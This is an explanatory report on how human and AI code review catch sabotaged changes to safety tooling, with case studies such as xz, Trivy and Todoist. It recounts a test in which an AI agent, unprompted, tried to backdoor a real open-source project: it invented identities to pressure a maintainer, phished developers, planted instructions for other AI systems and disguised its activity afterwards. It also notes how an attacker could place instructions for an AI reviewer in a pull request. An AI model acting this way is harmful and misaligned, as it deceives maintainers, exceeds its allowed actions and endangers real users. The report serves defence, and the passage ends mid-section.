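# Catching sabotaged changes to safety software with human and AI code review

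## What has to be protected and how a change reaches it

In code review, someone other than the author reads a change to a program before it becomes part of the program. Software teams do this mostly to find mistakes. Language models now do some of the reviewing, commenting on changes and, where a team allows it, approving them. Review is also a security measure against changes meant to do damage, which are harder to catch because their authors write them to look like routine work.

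A subverted contribution is a proposed change that looks legitimate but whose author wants it to weaken or misuse the software. Such a change can do unusual damage in safety tooling, which is software meant to find, prevent or limit harm from other software or from an AI system. People rely on safety tooling to check things for them, so they don't check the tooling itself. An honest mistake can have the same effect as a subverted contribution. A reviewer who sees only the code often can't tell which it is, but can refuse the change without knowing.

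### Three pieces of safety tooling

Trivy, an open-source scanner from Aqua Security, lists the components in a piece of software that have known security holes. Teams often run it in their build pipeline, the automated jobs that test, package and release code. A sabotaged scanner could miss security holes, or it could steal the passwords and keys that those jobs often have access to.

Inspect is a toolkit for testing AI models. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, develops it with Meridian Labs and uses it for many of its own evaluations of the most capable models. According to the *Inspect* guide, users build an evaluation from datasets, agents, tools and scorers, or pick one of over 200 ready-made ones. The scorer grades the model's answers. If somebody changed a scorer so that it missed some dangerous answers, a model would look safer than it is, and everyone who ran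 that evaluation afterwards would get the same wrong result.

The third example, openpilot, can hurt people directly. It is driver-assistance software from comma.ai that keeps a car in its lane and at a set distance from the vehicle ahead while the driver watches the road. comma.ai's *Safety* page gives two main requirements. The driver must always be able to take back control immediately, and the car must not change its path too quickly for the driver to react. To meet the second requirement, the code limits openpilot's steering and braking commands. Even at the maximum, the car needs 0.9 seconds to move one metre sideways. Anyone may publish a modified version, but comma.ai forbids weakening the driver monitoring or the checks on excessive steering and braking. A version that changes the safety code must keep all the safety tests and pass them.

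### Why a weakened safeguard can go unnoticed

Users are less likely to notice a broken safeguard than other broken software, because the features they want still work. A car with loosened steering limits drives as before on uneventful trips. A scanner that skips files finishes a little sooner and reports fewer problems, which can be mistaken for a good result.

HSE's *Proof Testing of Safety Instrumented Systems in the Onshore Chemical / Specialist Industry*, guidance from Britain's workplace safety regulator, divides the random failures of a protective system into safe and dangerous ones. A safe failure may shut the plant down unnecessarily, so people notice it. A dangerous failure may keep the system from working when the plant needs it, and it stays undetected if the built-in diagnostics miss it. The chance that such a failure has already happened grows with time, so operators run proof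 tests, in which they deliberately trigger the protective function to see whether it still works.

The comparison is limited because HSE is writing about parts that wear out at random, whereas a saboteur chooses the failure. On an open-source project, the saboteur can also read the tests beforehand and pick a failure that none of them covers.

Misuse can be just as hard to notice. In March 2026, attackers published malicious versions of Trivy. Aqua Security's *Ongoing Investigation and Continued Remediation* (2026) reports that the added code stole credentials before running the real scan. Users got the output they expected, and the affected jobs appeared to finish normally.

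### One change, from submission to release

A hypothetical scanner stops with an error whenever a file takes too long to unpack, and users complain. A contributor offers a nine-line fix that makes the scanner skip the file after thirty seconds. This would end the complaints, but it also leaves the skipped file out of the scanner's records, and the final report shows any file without a recorded problem as clean.

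The contributor submits this as a pull request, a proposed set of code changes with a title and a description. The title, "Stop scans from hanging on large files", is true. *PRWeaver* (Wang, Cheng and Xie, 2026), a study of AI reviewers, describes the pull request as the place where developers inspect a change, discuss it, ask for revisions and decide whether to accept it. The main part of a pull request is the diff, which shows the exact lines that the change adds and removes. Anyone who opens this one sees the nine lines and a little of the code around them. The part of the scanner that writes the report is in another file, which the contributor didn't change, so the diff doesn't show it. Reviewers can see the contributor's reasons only if the description gives them.

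Next the build pipeline runs the project's automated tests, and the reviewer sees a pass or a fail. Here everything passes, because nobody wrote a test for a file that times out. The contributor may even have added a test confirming that the scan now finishes. Some projects also keep exploit tests, which trigger a known vulnerability to check whether a fix has removed it, but these don't cover a new vulnerability like this one. A pass is therefore weaker evidence of safety than it seems. Wang and colleagues planted 208 attacks in ten real projects and kept only attacks that worked and passed the project's own relevant tests.

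Next, an AI reviewer comments on the pull request or approves or rejects it. This reviewer is a language model, often with tools for searching and running code. *SEVRA-BENCH* (Melo, Fogliato and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of harmful pull requests, describes what such a reviewer receives: the repository (the project's stored code), the diff, the title and description, the comments, and the messages attached to each saved step of the work. It receives no information about the author's reputation, the relations within the team or the project's private history. An AI reviewer could therefore find out what happens to the skipped file if it searches for the code that writes the report, but it can't check a claim in the description such as "we agreed on this in last week's call".

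An AI reviewer's settings also affect what it reports. Anthropic's *Code Review* product sends several AI agents through the diff and the surrounding code, each looking for a different kind of problem, then checks their findings against how the code actually behaves. By default it concentrates on bugs that would break the software in use and doesn't report missing tests. It does look for security holes, so it might well catch the skipped file. It probably wouldn't report that the time limit has no test of its own unless the team had asked for that.

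A human reviewer reads the same diff, along with the test results and the AI's comments, and may know things the model can't, such as who the contributor is and whether last week's call took place. But reviewers are usually short of time. Anthropic's *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code* reports that code output per engineer at the company grew 200% in a year, and that customers say many pull requests are skimmed rather than read closely. Anthropic sells a product to address this, so its account should be treated with some caution, though the complaint is familiar. Some changes also can't be reviewed by reading the diff. If a pull request replaces an image, the diff may show only raw file contents, which a person can't interpret.

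That last example comes from SLSA, an industry specification for protecting software on its way from author to user. It lists many threats, most with countermeasures. The current version, 1.2, explicitly does not address authors who trick reviewers into approving bad code, or reviewers who approve code without reading it. SLSA can require a second person to approve the nine lines, but it cannot ensure that the person understands them.

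After reviewers approve a pull request, a maintainer (someone with the authority to merge changes and publish releases) merges it, accepting it into the shared code. The maintainer sees that the tests passed and the reviewers approved, but the change may have been edited since then. SLSA describes an author who gets a good version approved and then edits it before the merge. A project can prevent this by having the platform cancel approvals whenever the change is modified.

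Finally, the build pipeline turns the shared code into the package that users download, which reviewers don't normally look at. SLSA separates source integrity from build integrity. Source integrity means that the code reflects what its producer intended and went through the agreed process. Build integrity means that the package was built from that code, unaltered. Reading diffs helps protect source integrity but does very little for build integrity. In the event-stream case, one of SLSA's examples, an attacker published a malicious version of a small component without changing its source to match, so even a perfect review of the source would have found nothing. In the invented scanner, the flaw is in the source, and a package that matches that source exactly delivers it to everyone who updates.

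### Who might have sent it

The nine lines would look the same whoever wrote them, but the author's position decides how much stands in the way.

An outsider can open a pull request on most public projects, but somebody else has to merge it, so review is the main obstacle. A trusted contributor acting in bad faith has a record of useful work and perhaps the right to approve or merge other people's changes, as the person who planted the xz backdoor did. A human reviewer's extra knowledge of the contributor then works against the project, because the contributor's good reputation is part of the deception. Two trusted people can also collude, one writing the change and the other approving it. SLSA offers little against this beyond asking for more reviewers or more senior ones, and it warns of diminishing returns.

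A change made from a stolen account carries a genuine name, but someone else made it. The account may be a service account, which runs automated jobs and doesn't belong to a person. In the Trivy attack, the intruders used one to trigger the release of a malicious version. An account with that much authority can bypass review altogether, however good the reviewers are.

The newest source of changes is an AI agent that writes code and opens pull requests itself. It might submit something harmful because a person told it to, because text it read misled it, or because its training left it with aims its operators never intended. In August 2026, GitHub, which hosts much of the world's open-source code, extended its Copilot reviewer to pull requests written by bots, including Copilot's own coding agent, so one company's product can now both write and review a change (GitHub, 2026). SLSA describes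 an older risk, in which a person who controls both a bot account and a personal account writes a change with one and approves it with the other. To prevent this, projects commonly bar bots from contributing or reviewing, or ask for more human reviews. Whoever instructs an AI agent is in much the same position as the person with two accounts.

### Advice and approval

An advisory AI reviewer leaves comments, and somebody else decides whether to merge the change. Anthropic's Code Review works this way. The check it adds to a pull request always ends as "neutral", even if the review found a serious bug, crashed or ran out of time, so the check itself doesn't block a merge. A team that wants the findings to block merges has to write its own rule.

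In the other arrangement, the model's approval counts towards the number of approvals a project requires. GitHub's *Copilot code review can now approve pull requests* (2026) describes both an assessment that doesn't count towards that number and an approval that does if an administrator has switched the feature on. Anthropic called approval "still a human call" when it introduced Code Review in March 2026, but its *Claude Approvals*, now in public beta, lets a team write a policy under which Claude approves changes to chosen parts of the code.

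The documentation for Claude Approvals describes how a change can merge when nobody but its author has looked at it. If the policy requires one person, the author can be that person. If the policy lets Claude approve and doesn't require a Code Review, Claude can approve a change that nothing has reviewed. Someone auditing a project therefore has to find out whether an AI approval was based on a close reading of the code or only on a rule that matched the file's location.

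### Three rates

The block rate is the share of harmful changes, such as pull requests that weaken a safety check, that a reviewer refuses for any reason. The diagnosis rate is the share for which the reviewer names the actual flaw.

| What the reviewer does | Pull requests | Blocked | Diagnosed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refuses and names the weakened check | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Refuses because tests are missing or the code is untidy | 3 | 3 | 0 |
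| Approves, but names the weakened check in a comment | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Approves and notices nothing | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 10 | 7 | 5 |

The block rate is 70% and the diagnosis rate is 50%. The three refusals in the second row may not last, because the submitters can add the tests, tidy the code and resubmit, leaving the reviewer with no objection. Melo and colleagues' benchmark reviews each pull request only once and leaves out attackers who revise after a refusal, so a block rate measured that way probably overstates how well the reviewer stops sabotage.

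Published figures also differ in what they count as a success. Melo and colleagues report a "refusal rate", which is the block rate, and a "security reason rate", which is close to the diagnosis rate but counts only refusals. The security reason rate would be 40% on the ten pull requests above. Wang and colleagues credit a reviewer when at least one finding identifies what the planted code makes possible and ties it to the right pull request, even if the reviewer would have let the change through. They would probably credit all five.

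Whoever scores the reviews must also decide how exact a diagnosis has to be. Many of the reviewers that Melo and colleagues tested wrote that removing a bounds check (a test that keeps a program inside its own memory) "introduces out-of-bounds reads", but never explained what an attacker could do with them. The security reason rate is low for such flaws, although a maintainer would have learned enough from the comment to refuse the change. A case from Wang and colleagues, by contrast, rightly counts as a miss. Two edits to a "trust this browser" feature together let a stolen login cookie keep working after the owner reset the password. The AI reviewer described both edits correctly, but took them for a deliberate trade-off between security and convenience and raised no security finding.

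The false alarm rate is the share of harmless changes that a reviewer flags as harmful. SEVRA-BENCH contains only harmful pull requests, so a reviewer that refused everything would get a perfect refusal rate there, though no team could work with it. Because nearly all changes are harmless, even a low false alarm rate can produce far more false alarms than real ones. If a project receives 500 harmless changes and one subverted contribution a month, a reviewer with a 4% false alarm rate gives the team 20 false alarms and at most one real one to read.

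## Recorded cases of sabotage and what caught them

Researchers can measure block rates and diagnosis rates in tests because they plant the harmful changes and know how many there are. Nobody knows how many real attacks there have been, but the records of known attacks show who submitted the change, who looked at it and what exposed it. Among five attacks from 2024 and 2026, only one is known to have failed because a reviewer rejected the change. In the other four, the attacker either had the right to merge or used an account that the project trusted.

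### Two years of useful work

xz is a compression library, code that other programs use to shrink and unpack files. On Debian, Ubuntu, Fedora and some other Linux systems, the program that handles remote logins also loaded part of it, so whoever controlled xz could interfere with logins. An attacker using the name Jia Tan got that control by working on the project, and used it to plant a backdoor, a hidden way in, a little over two years after first appearing.

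*Timeline of the xz open source attack* (2024) begins in October 2021, when Jia Tan sent the project a harmless patch. Lasse Collin, who maintained xz as an unpaid hobby, first merged a change from Jia Tan the following February. That spring, complaints under other names appeared on the project's mailing list. "Jigar Kumar" objected that patches were taking too long, and "Dennis Ens" suggested that Collin hand over part of the work. Many of the email addresses involved turn up nowhere else on the internet, even in leaked data, so the complainers were probably invented. In late June, Collin wrote that Jia Tan was "practically a co-maintainer already". By the end of 2022 Jia Tan was merging changes directly, and in March 2023 they published their first release.

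Some of the preparation did go through an honest maintainer, Collin. In June 2023 "Hans Jansen", another person with no other trace online, sent a performance improvement that the backdoor later depended on. Collin reworked the final version before Jia Tan merged it. The change could have been innocent, and to object to it, Collin would have had to guess that a backdoor would use it eight months later.

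Another change, from February 2024, stopped xz from using a safeguard called Landlock, a Linux feature that restricts what a program may do and so limits the damage if someone takes control of it. The edit looked like a mistake. The project's records name Collin as the committer, and according to the timeline he probably overlooked the error, although Jia Tan may have forged his name. Nobody has established why the attacker wanted the change.

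Jia Tan also gained control over some of the project's warnings. From November 2022, bug reports went to both Collin and Jia Tan. In March 2023, Jia Tan changed the settings of OSS-Fuzz, a Google service that finds faults in open-source programs by feeding them malformed input, so that its reports on xz went to Jia Tan.

Jia Tan merged the backdoor on 23 February 2024 without needing anyone's approval and published a release containing it the next day. Part of the attack was in the package that users download but not in the source repository, much as in the event-stream case.

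Andres Freund, a software engineer with no role in reviewing xz, found the backdoor while investigating a slowdown. He privately warned Debian and a security mailing list for Linux distributors on 28 March, 33 days after the first malicious release. The backdoor could have been found earlier. On 4 March, an automated tool on Red Hat's systems began to report memory errors caused by the backdoor's code, but everyone expected Jia Tan, the attacker, to explain them. Within days Jia Tan published a supposed fix, then replaced the backdoor with a version that didn't cause the errors.

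The backdoor would have let the attacker run commands on a vulnerable machine without logging in. It reached Debian's development versions and the beta of Fedora 40, and Debian added the second malicious release a day before Freund's warning. The timeline records no case of anyone using the backdoor, but Debian still had to stop building packages while it rebuilt its build machines.

In late February a developer had already proposed that systemd stop depending on xz. The login program loaded xz through systemd, so the change would apparently have defeated the attack once distributors adopted it. The developer knew nothing of the backdoor and proposed the change as part of a general effort to trim dependencies.

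### An AI agent with invented friends

In July 2026 strangers again pressed a maintainer to accept code. This time an AI agent had invented them, during a test at AISI.

According to AISI's *Incident Report*, an agent running on Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 tried to insert malicious code into a real, publicly used open-source project during a test of how well AI agents can hack. Nobody had told it to do this, and it was looking for a way to complete its task. In AISI's tests, an agent works alone on a simulated network, on a task such as finding a protected piece of data. This exercise compared two such networks in 122 runs with seven models. AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access and switched off the filters that the models' developers use to block dangerous hacking.

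The agent opened a pull request, researched the project's maintainers and created several fake identities to pressure one maintainer to approve the code. The maintainer recognised the code as malicious and refused. When someone publicly challenged the pull request, the agent edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless and considered starting again under a new name. The attempt lasted 34 hours, according to The Hacker News' *Claude Mythos 5 Tried to Backdoor a Real Open-Source Project in Testing* (2026).

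The agent also tried to bypass the maintainer. The Record reports phishing emails to real developers, and AISI describes messages meant to persuade people, or their AI coding tools, to run harmful code. One suspicious member of the public opened the code only in an isolated environment. The agent also planted instructions where it expected other AI systems to read and follow them. An attacker could target an AI reviewer the same way, by putting instructions in a pull request's description or comments.

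On the morning of 28 July, AISI's general network security monitoring flagged data leaving a test machine through Tor, a network that disguises where internet traffic comes from. Staff began reading the agent's activity within minutes, found the pull request, and had stopped every run within an hour of the alert. The unsanctioned activity had started on 25 July, and AISI had nothing monitoring the evaluation itself as it ran. AISI found no resulting harm, and it worked with GitHub to remove what the agent had left behind. It concedes that in several cases the margin was narrow and depended on people being alert.

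It isn't clear how often an agent would do this elsewhere. AISI counted 19 actions outside the limits of the test, in 10 of the 122 runs. Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions in its 43 runs, most of them as part of one connected effort. In some runs the agent had concluded from a faulty prompt that the task had no permitted solution, which may have pushed it towards more extreme methods. But in others it behaved the same way even though it had everything it needed to solve the task properly. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) notes that the model was deliberately run without its cyber safeguards.

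In August AISI could not tell whether the agent had understood that its targets were real, so it replayed the scenario in *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident*, published in October 2026. The model did not attack less often when told that the target was a real and unrelated person, even though it often said, when asked separately, that such an attack would be harmful. Newer Claude models attacked less, but they also said more often that they were being tested, which makes the improvement harder to interpret. Anthropic's October report, *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident*, called the conduct "a severe form of dishonesty". A project that receives pull requests from AI agents therefore can't assume that an agent will hold back because its actions would harm real people.

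The maintainer's refusal is good evidence that a person can resist this kind of pressure, but the maintainer had an easier task than Collin. The agent arrived with no history of useful work and pushed for a few days. Jia Tan had been helping for months before anyone asked Collin to give up control, and by then Collin had good reason to be grateful. An agent that first spent a year sending honest fixes would be a much harder test, and nobody has reported such a case.

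In early 2026, malicious changes got into Plone, an open-source system for managing websites, but they too were found before any release included them.

### A release that nobody reviewed

The attackers who compromised Trivy in March 2026 had stolen the means of publishing it, so no reviewer had a pull request to refuse.

Aqua Security traces the attack to late February, when the intruders exploited a misconfiguration in the project's automated jobs and stole a token, or digital key, with broad permissions. The Trivy team disclosed that break-in on 1 March and replaced its credentials, but missed some. On 19 March, at about 17:43 UTC, the attackers used credentials that still worked to publish a malicious version of the scanner, 0.69.4. They also tampered with two add-ons that teams use to install and run Trivy in their build pipelines. They replaced 76 of the 77 versions of one add-on, trivy-action.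 As a result, pipelines that had been using an older version for months began running the attackers' code, although their owners had changed nothing.

The Trivy team identified the attack at about 20:38, just under three hours after it began. According to Aqua, the malicious scanner remained available until 21:42 and the altered trivy-action until 05:40 the next morning, about twelve hours after the attack started. Yet Aqua also reports that the team contained the attack when it was identified.

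On 22 March, while Aqua was bringing in Sygnia, an incident-response company, the team noticed that the attackers had returned. They had published two more malicious versions on Docker Hub, a library of ready-to-run software, and made some of Aqua's internal repositories public. Docker's *Trivy supply chain compromise* (2026) warns everyone who downloaded the affected versions there between the evening of 19 March and the early hours of 23 March, a period of 79 hours. By then Aqua had known about the original break-in for three weeks. It had noticed the attackers twice and failed both times to shut them out completely, and code review could not have fixed that.

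The sabotage mostly harmed Trivy's users. Aqua told anyone who had run an affected version to treat every password and key it could access as stolen. It added that attackers were already using stolen publishing keys to spread malware through npm, the main registry of JavaScript packages. The malware could therefore reach people who had never used Trivy if they installed a package whose developer had used it.

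Aqua's paid products were not compromised. The company builds them on separate systems and adds code from the open-source version only after a delay and a security review. The delay alone might have been enough, because version 0.69.4 was removed within hours. Aqua is less clear about why one version of trivy-action was unaffected. In one place it credits a GitHub feature that prevents changes to published releases, and in another it suggests that the attackers had their own reasons for leaving that version alone. This case is therefore ambiguous evidence that the feature works against such attacks.

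Nearly all of this comes from the company the attackers broke into. Robert, a blogger who had declined to recommend Trivy until Aqua published a full analysis, notes that the first advisories came quickly but the useful detail took thirteen days. A team deciding on 20 March which of its passwords to replace had much less information than is available now.

### An AI reviewer that saw nothing unusual

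The November 2026 breach of Todoist, a task-management app made by Doist, is the only one of these attacks in which an AI reviewer is known to have looked at the attacker's changes, though Todoist isn't safety software.

The reviewer was the company's own tool, Doistbot. Prasad (2026) described it in *State-of-the-art code reviews for less than $2*, published on the company's engineering blog on 3 November, nineteen days before the attack. By August 2025 Todoist's engineers were producing pull requests faster than they could review them, so they tried having a model make a first pass. The team planned to drop the experiment if it added more noise than help, but it spread through the company. By November 2026 Doistbot was doing about 4,500 reviews a month, at an average cost of under two dollars each. Prasad presents it as a complement to human review and calls it critical to how Todoist builds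 software.

It began as a tool for improving code. The first version received the diff and the team's conventions, architecture and idea of good practice. Prasad shows two useful early comments, one about a duplicated function and one about a placeholder that a developer had forgotten to replace. A reviewer can be very good at finding such problems without checking whether the author means harm.

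The attack began on Sunday 22 November. Lazzaroni (2026), in *Todoist : une cyberattaque expose les données de milliers d'utilisateurs*, gives the sequence, in UTC:

| Time | What happened |
|---|---|
| 22 November, 14:04 | The attacker starts using a stolen credential for the system that stores Todoist's code, and goes on to change automated jobs in three repositories to collect more credentials |
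| 23 November, 06:06 | The attacker obtains an administrator's credential for the staff login system, then takes over an employee's account |
| 08:20 to 08:22 | The attacker creates new accounts to keep the access |
| 09:08 | The attacker can query databases and run commands on the live service |
| 12:45 to 12:51 | The attacker downloads account records for about 6% of users |
| 17:01 | Monitoring flags an unexpected administrator account |

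The alarm came almost 27 hours after the attacker's first step, and the attacker spent nearly eight of those hours inside the live service. The main download took six minutes and ended more than four hours before anyone at Todoist knew of the attack. After the alarm, staff quickly found the attacker's access and began to revoke it.

Doistbot, Todoist's AI code reviewer, had let the changes to the automated jobs through. *Todoist's AI Code Reviewer Waved Through the Hacker's Data-Theft Code, CEO Admits* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the chief executive, Amir Salihefendić, wrote on X the following weekend that Doistbot had treated the changes "like completely normal PRs". It did so although it ran on some of the best models available, including, he believed, OpenAI's Astra 6.2. He thought a junior developer would have raised the alarm. The article, from the small news site Paktechstan, is a second-hand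 account of his posts, so the details deserve some caution. However, the admission that Doistbot missed the changes is against the company's interest, so it is unlikely to have been made up.

Salihefendić blamed the instructions, which hadn't told Doistbot clearly enough to look for code that sends data out of the company. The team added such a check on the evening of 24 November, a day after the alarm. He says that the improved reviewer now detects these attempts and that models won't do so "out of the box". The second claim is plausible, since a reviewer set up to comment on quality may not check where a job sends its results. But he gave no figures, and detecting an attack that the instructions were written for is fairly weak evidence that the reviewer will catch the next one. The new check could also raise many false alarms, because automated jobs often send data to outside services for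 legitimate reasons. Datadog, which sells monitoring software, runs a system built specifically to detect malicious pull requests.

On the Sunday, Salihefendić added that the reviewer was not the root of the problem. The pull requests had come from a trusted developer's account. His company's leading but unconfirmed theory was that someone had compromised an employee's device. *Todoist confirms data breach* (Fadilpašić, 2026) reports that an employee lost the credentials, which is more definite than the company's position. *Todoist says an attacker copied sign-in details from some older accounts* (SafeinAI, 2026) quotes Todoist's incident notice, in which the company said it had not established how the attacker got the credential.

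It is unclear whether a human reviewer would have done better. A colleague might have asked why this developer was editing automated jobs in three repositories on a Sunday, or might have seen a familiar name and approved the changes. Salihefendić's claim about a junior developer is a guess made after the event. Faisal's article leaves open whether a person also approved the pull requests, so the case may include an unreported human failure.

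It is also unclear how much a refusal would have achieved. A refusal protects a project only if the altered jobs can't run without approval, and Faisal doesn't say whether Todoist required approval. The attacker would still have held a working credential and could have tried something else. But a warning would still have helped a lot. If the pull requests came early on the Sunday, staff could have acted on it during much of the sixteen hours before the attacker obtained an administrator's credential.

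The stolen records contained email addresses, account creation dates and passwords scrambled with an old method that guessing can sometimes defeat. Todoist had kept these old versions so that users who hadn't changed their passwords in more than ten years could still log in. Todoist gives only the percentage, but Faisal estimates that roughly three million accounts were affected, based on more than 50 million users. Todoist says it found no sign that the attacker signed in to any of these accounts.

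The attacker took more sensitive data from smaller groups of users. The attacker searched the tasks and comments of about 0.001% of users, or about 500 people by Faisal's figure, for passwords and keys to other services, and found some. For about 0.003% of users, the attacker took tokens that connect Todoist to other software. The attacker also ran a similar search of Outlook mailboxes linked to the app, which returned subjects, senders and the opening lines of messages. Todoist warned these users that deleting a password from a task doesn't help once someone may have copied it, and that they have to replace it at the service it belongs to.

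Todoist's investigation found no changes to the app's code. All the damage came through the automated jobs and the credentials they exposed. A team that reviews its product carefully but its build pipeline casually could have missed the attack. Todoist has since tightened its staff logins and limited what its automated jobs can do.

A similar attack hit 1Password, which makes a password manager, the same week. The company began investigating on 19 November after signs that someone had got into an employee's GitHub account (1Password, 2026). The intruder had used the account to copy source code and push malicious code to the company's internal services, and that code downloaded customers' names, email addresses and account details. 1Password says the code could not read customers' stored passwords, because they are encrypted with keys that only the customers hold. It doesn't say what review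 the code went through or how long the intruder had access. 1Password disabled the account, restored clean versions of the affected service and replaced the credentials that the intruder might have seen.

### The cases side by side

| Case | Who sent the change | Review it met | What raised the alarm | How long that took | Known harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| xz, 2024 | A maintainer who had earned the role with more than a year of useful work | None needed for the backdoor; Collin had handled some of the preparation | An engineer studying a slowdown | 33 days from the first malicious release | Backdoor in test versions of Debian and Fedora; no recorded use |
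| Trivy, March 2026 | Intruders using stolen credentials | None | The Trivy team | About 3 hours on 19 March; the intruders were back on 22 March | Users' passwords and keys exposed, with malware spreading through npm |
| AISI test, July 2026 | An AI agent using fake identities | A human maintainer, who refused | The maintainer's reading of the code and, separately, AISI's network monitoring | Monitoring alert about 3 days after the activity began | None found |
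| 1Password, November 2026 | An intruder using an employee's account | Not disclosed | Signs of a break-in to that account | Not disclosed | Names, email addresses and account details copied, along with source code |
| Todoist, November 2026 | An intruder using a trusted developer's account | An AI reviewer, which saw nothing wrong; human review unknown | Monitoring that flagged an unexpected administrator account | Almost 27 hours | Account records of about 6% of users; some tokens, task text and email excerpts |

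A single case in the table is enough to show that a failure is possible. The Todoist case shows that a reviewer built on good models may not notice theft it hasn't been asked to look for, and xz shows that a long record of good work doesn't guarantee that the next change is safe. In three of the five cases the attacker used stolen credentials, which suggests that a project should protect its developers' accounts as carefully as it reads their code.

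These five cases can't be used to estimate a detection rate. Review stopped one of them, or 20%, but the count leaves out sabotage that nobody has noticed and harmful pull requests that maintainers rejected without writing about them. The share stopped in review would be 2% if 45 more attacks had got through unnoticed, and 93% if maintainers had instead quietly rejected 50 more. The public record doesn't show which is closer to the truth. The times in the fifth column also leave out undetected sabotage, and a change that has sat unnoticed in a scanner for five years would lengthen them.

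The table is also not a sound basis for ranking human reviewers against AI reviewers. The maintainer in the AISI case was reviewing a stranger's code, while Doistbot was reviewing code that appeared to come from a colleague. In a fair comparison, someone who knows the number of harmful changes would give the same ones to both. Researchers at the University of Minnesota did something similar when they sent flawed patches to the maintainers of Linux.

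## What human reviewers catch

In 2013, Edmundson and colleagues hired 30 developers to review a small web application with seven known vulnerabilities. None found all seven, and the more experienced developers weren't reliably better. Those who reported more real vulnerabilities also tended to report more false ones, so some of the difference between reviewers may reflect how willing they were to report a problem rather than how skilled they were.

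### Two flaws with the same cause

Braz, Fregnan and colleagues (2021), in *Why Don't Developers Detect Improper Input Validation?*, tested 146 people, 105 of whom had at least three years of professional experience. Each person reviewed a change of about 140 lines to a program that manages employees' holidays. The researchers did not mention security beforehand. They had left out a check on user input in one of two ways, chosen at random for each participant.

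In one version of the program, the code put the user's text straight into a database command, so an attacker could alter the command. This flaw, called SQL injection, is a textbook example, and 52 of 80 participants (65%) found it. In the other version, an employee could buy a negative number of holiday days and receive money for them. Only 14 of 66 participants (21%) noticed, although both flaws need the same kind of fix and the second takes no security training to understand. Most participants probably recognised the SQL injection because they had seen it before, whereas they had to ask what a dishonest user might try in order to find the other flaw.

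The researchers then told participants that the code contained a vulnerability, without saying what kind, and let them look again. Another 13 people found the SQL injection and 7 more found the negative number. The remaining 60 people, or 41%, never found theirs. Some of those who missed the negative number had mistaken an ordinary bug, which the researchers had planted to check that people were making an effort, for the vulnerability. A maintainer who made that mistake would ask for the bug to be fixed, think the review had worked, and merge the vulnerability.

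### Asking people to look for security problems

*Less is More* (Braz, Aeberhard and colleagues, 2022) measured how much the instructions given to reviewers matter. The study's 150 participants reviewed a 160-line change that lets people register for a website. The change had two flaws: an error message that copied sensitive data into a log file, and an outdated method of scrambling passwords. One group got no special instructions. The researchers asked the other three groups to look for security problems, and also gave two of those groups a checklist. One checklist had 22 general questions, and the other had seven that fitted this change.

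| Instructions | Participants | Found the log flaw | Found the password flaw |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing about security | 33 | 1 (3%) | 7 (21%) |
| Look for security problems | 41 | 19 (46%) | 25 (61%) |
| The same, with the general checklist | 35 | 16 (46%) | 20 (57%) |
| The same, with the tailored checklist | 41 | 19 (46%) | 28 (68%) |

The request alone accounts for nearly all of the improvement. The checklists had no significant further effect, even though the researchers had written the short one with these two flaws in mind. The paper describes the instructed participants as eight times more likely to find a vulnerability, but that figure is an odds ratio, and the share who found the password flaw roughly tripled.

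People in the first group gave reasons for what they missed. One had been "optimizing for code structure/readability/architecture instead of security". Three said finding such a flaw wasn't their responsibility, and one assumed somebody else would do a separate security assessment. That assumption is even easier to make when an AI reviewer has already approved the change.

The experiment is fairly good evidence that teams maintaining safety tooling should ask every reviewer to look for security problems, which takes almost no effort. After the breach, Todoist's chief executive similarly blamed the instructions given to his company's AI reviewer. But about half of the participants who were told to look for security problems still missed the log flaw. Every participant reviewed a change containing both flaws, so the experiment can't show how many false alarms the request would cause on harmless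 changes.

The effect may also fade. Participants got the request once, for a single review, and a maintainer who sees the same sentence on every pull request may stop noticing it. Real reviewers who stay vigilant also rarely find a vulnerability. *Identifying the characteristics of vulnerable code changes* (2014) found 413 vulnerable changes among 267,046 review requests in ten open-source projects, or about one in 650. The true number is probably higher, since some vulnerabilities remain undiscovered, but a reviewer would still go a long time between vulnerable changes.

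### What gets missed on a real project

*Why Security Defects Go Unnoticed during Code Reviews?* (Paul, Turzo and Bosu, 2021) examined ordinary reviews in Chromium OS, a large open-source operating system that requires review of every change. It compared 516 reviews in which reviewers caught a security defect with 374 in which they missed one, to see how the missed defects differed from the caught ones. The two groups were collected separately, so the numbers don't mean that reviewers caught 58% of defects.

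How often reviewers caught a defect depended heavily on its type. They caught all 53 uses of functions known to be dangerous, and 88% of race conditions, in which parts of a program running at the same time interfere with each other. They missed 72 of 81 failures to check input and 58 of 66 faults in access control, the code that decides who may do what. Paul and colleagues noticed that reviewers tended to catch defects visible in a few lines and miss those that required running the code or understanding a lot of the surrounding program.

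This is a problem for safety tooling, much of which exists to check input and refuse access. The nine-line change to the hypothetical scanner is also the kind that people miss, because it causes harm through code in another file.

The best predictor of a missed defect was the number of directories, or folders, that a change touched. The numbers of files and changed lines were so closely correlated with it that the researchers kept only directories in their model. Changes that span many files are therefore riskier to review, but the study can't show whether the cause is their spread or their size. Paul and colleagues advise developers to avoid scattered changes where they can and reviewers to spend longer on the rest. Splitting up a large change is sensible for honest work but helps less against a saboteur, who can submit the pieces months apart, as apparently happened with xz.

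Reviewers were also more likely to find security defects when the review took longer, when they had reviewed the same file before, and when the author had labelled the change as a bug fix. People who had done the most reviews overall did worse. Paul and colleagues suggest that these reviewers were tired or hurried, or that finding security defects is a separate skill that general reviewing doesn't teach. Their data can't distinguish between these explanations.

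The number of reviewers had no significant effect. *SeRe* (2026), a paper on security-related reviews, describes a similar result from Thompson and Wagner, who studied 3,126 open-source projects. Projects with more thorough reviews had fewer vulnerabilities, but the number of reviewers mattered little. Requiring two approvals stops one person from merging a change alone, which would have been useful in the xz project. But a second approval seems to help little in finding flaws unless the second person reads closely.

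Even when a reviewer notices a problem, the project may not fix it. *Toward Effective Secure Code Reviews* (Charoenwet et al., 2024) examined 135,560 review comments from OpenSSL, which encrypts much of the internet's traffic, and the programming language PHP. Developers tried to address 39% to 41% of the security concerns reviewers raised. They merely acknowledged another 30% to 36%, and 18% to 20% went unfixed because people disagreed about the solution.

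Some of those concerns may have been minor or mistaken, so leaving them unresolved wasn't always wrong. Still, a project could have a high diagnosis rate and merge many of the flaws its reviewers had identified. One remedy would be to require someone other than the author to close each security concern before the merge.

### When the flaw is deliberate

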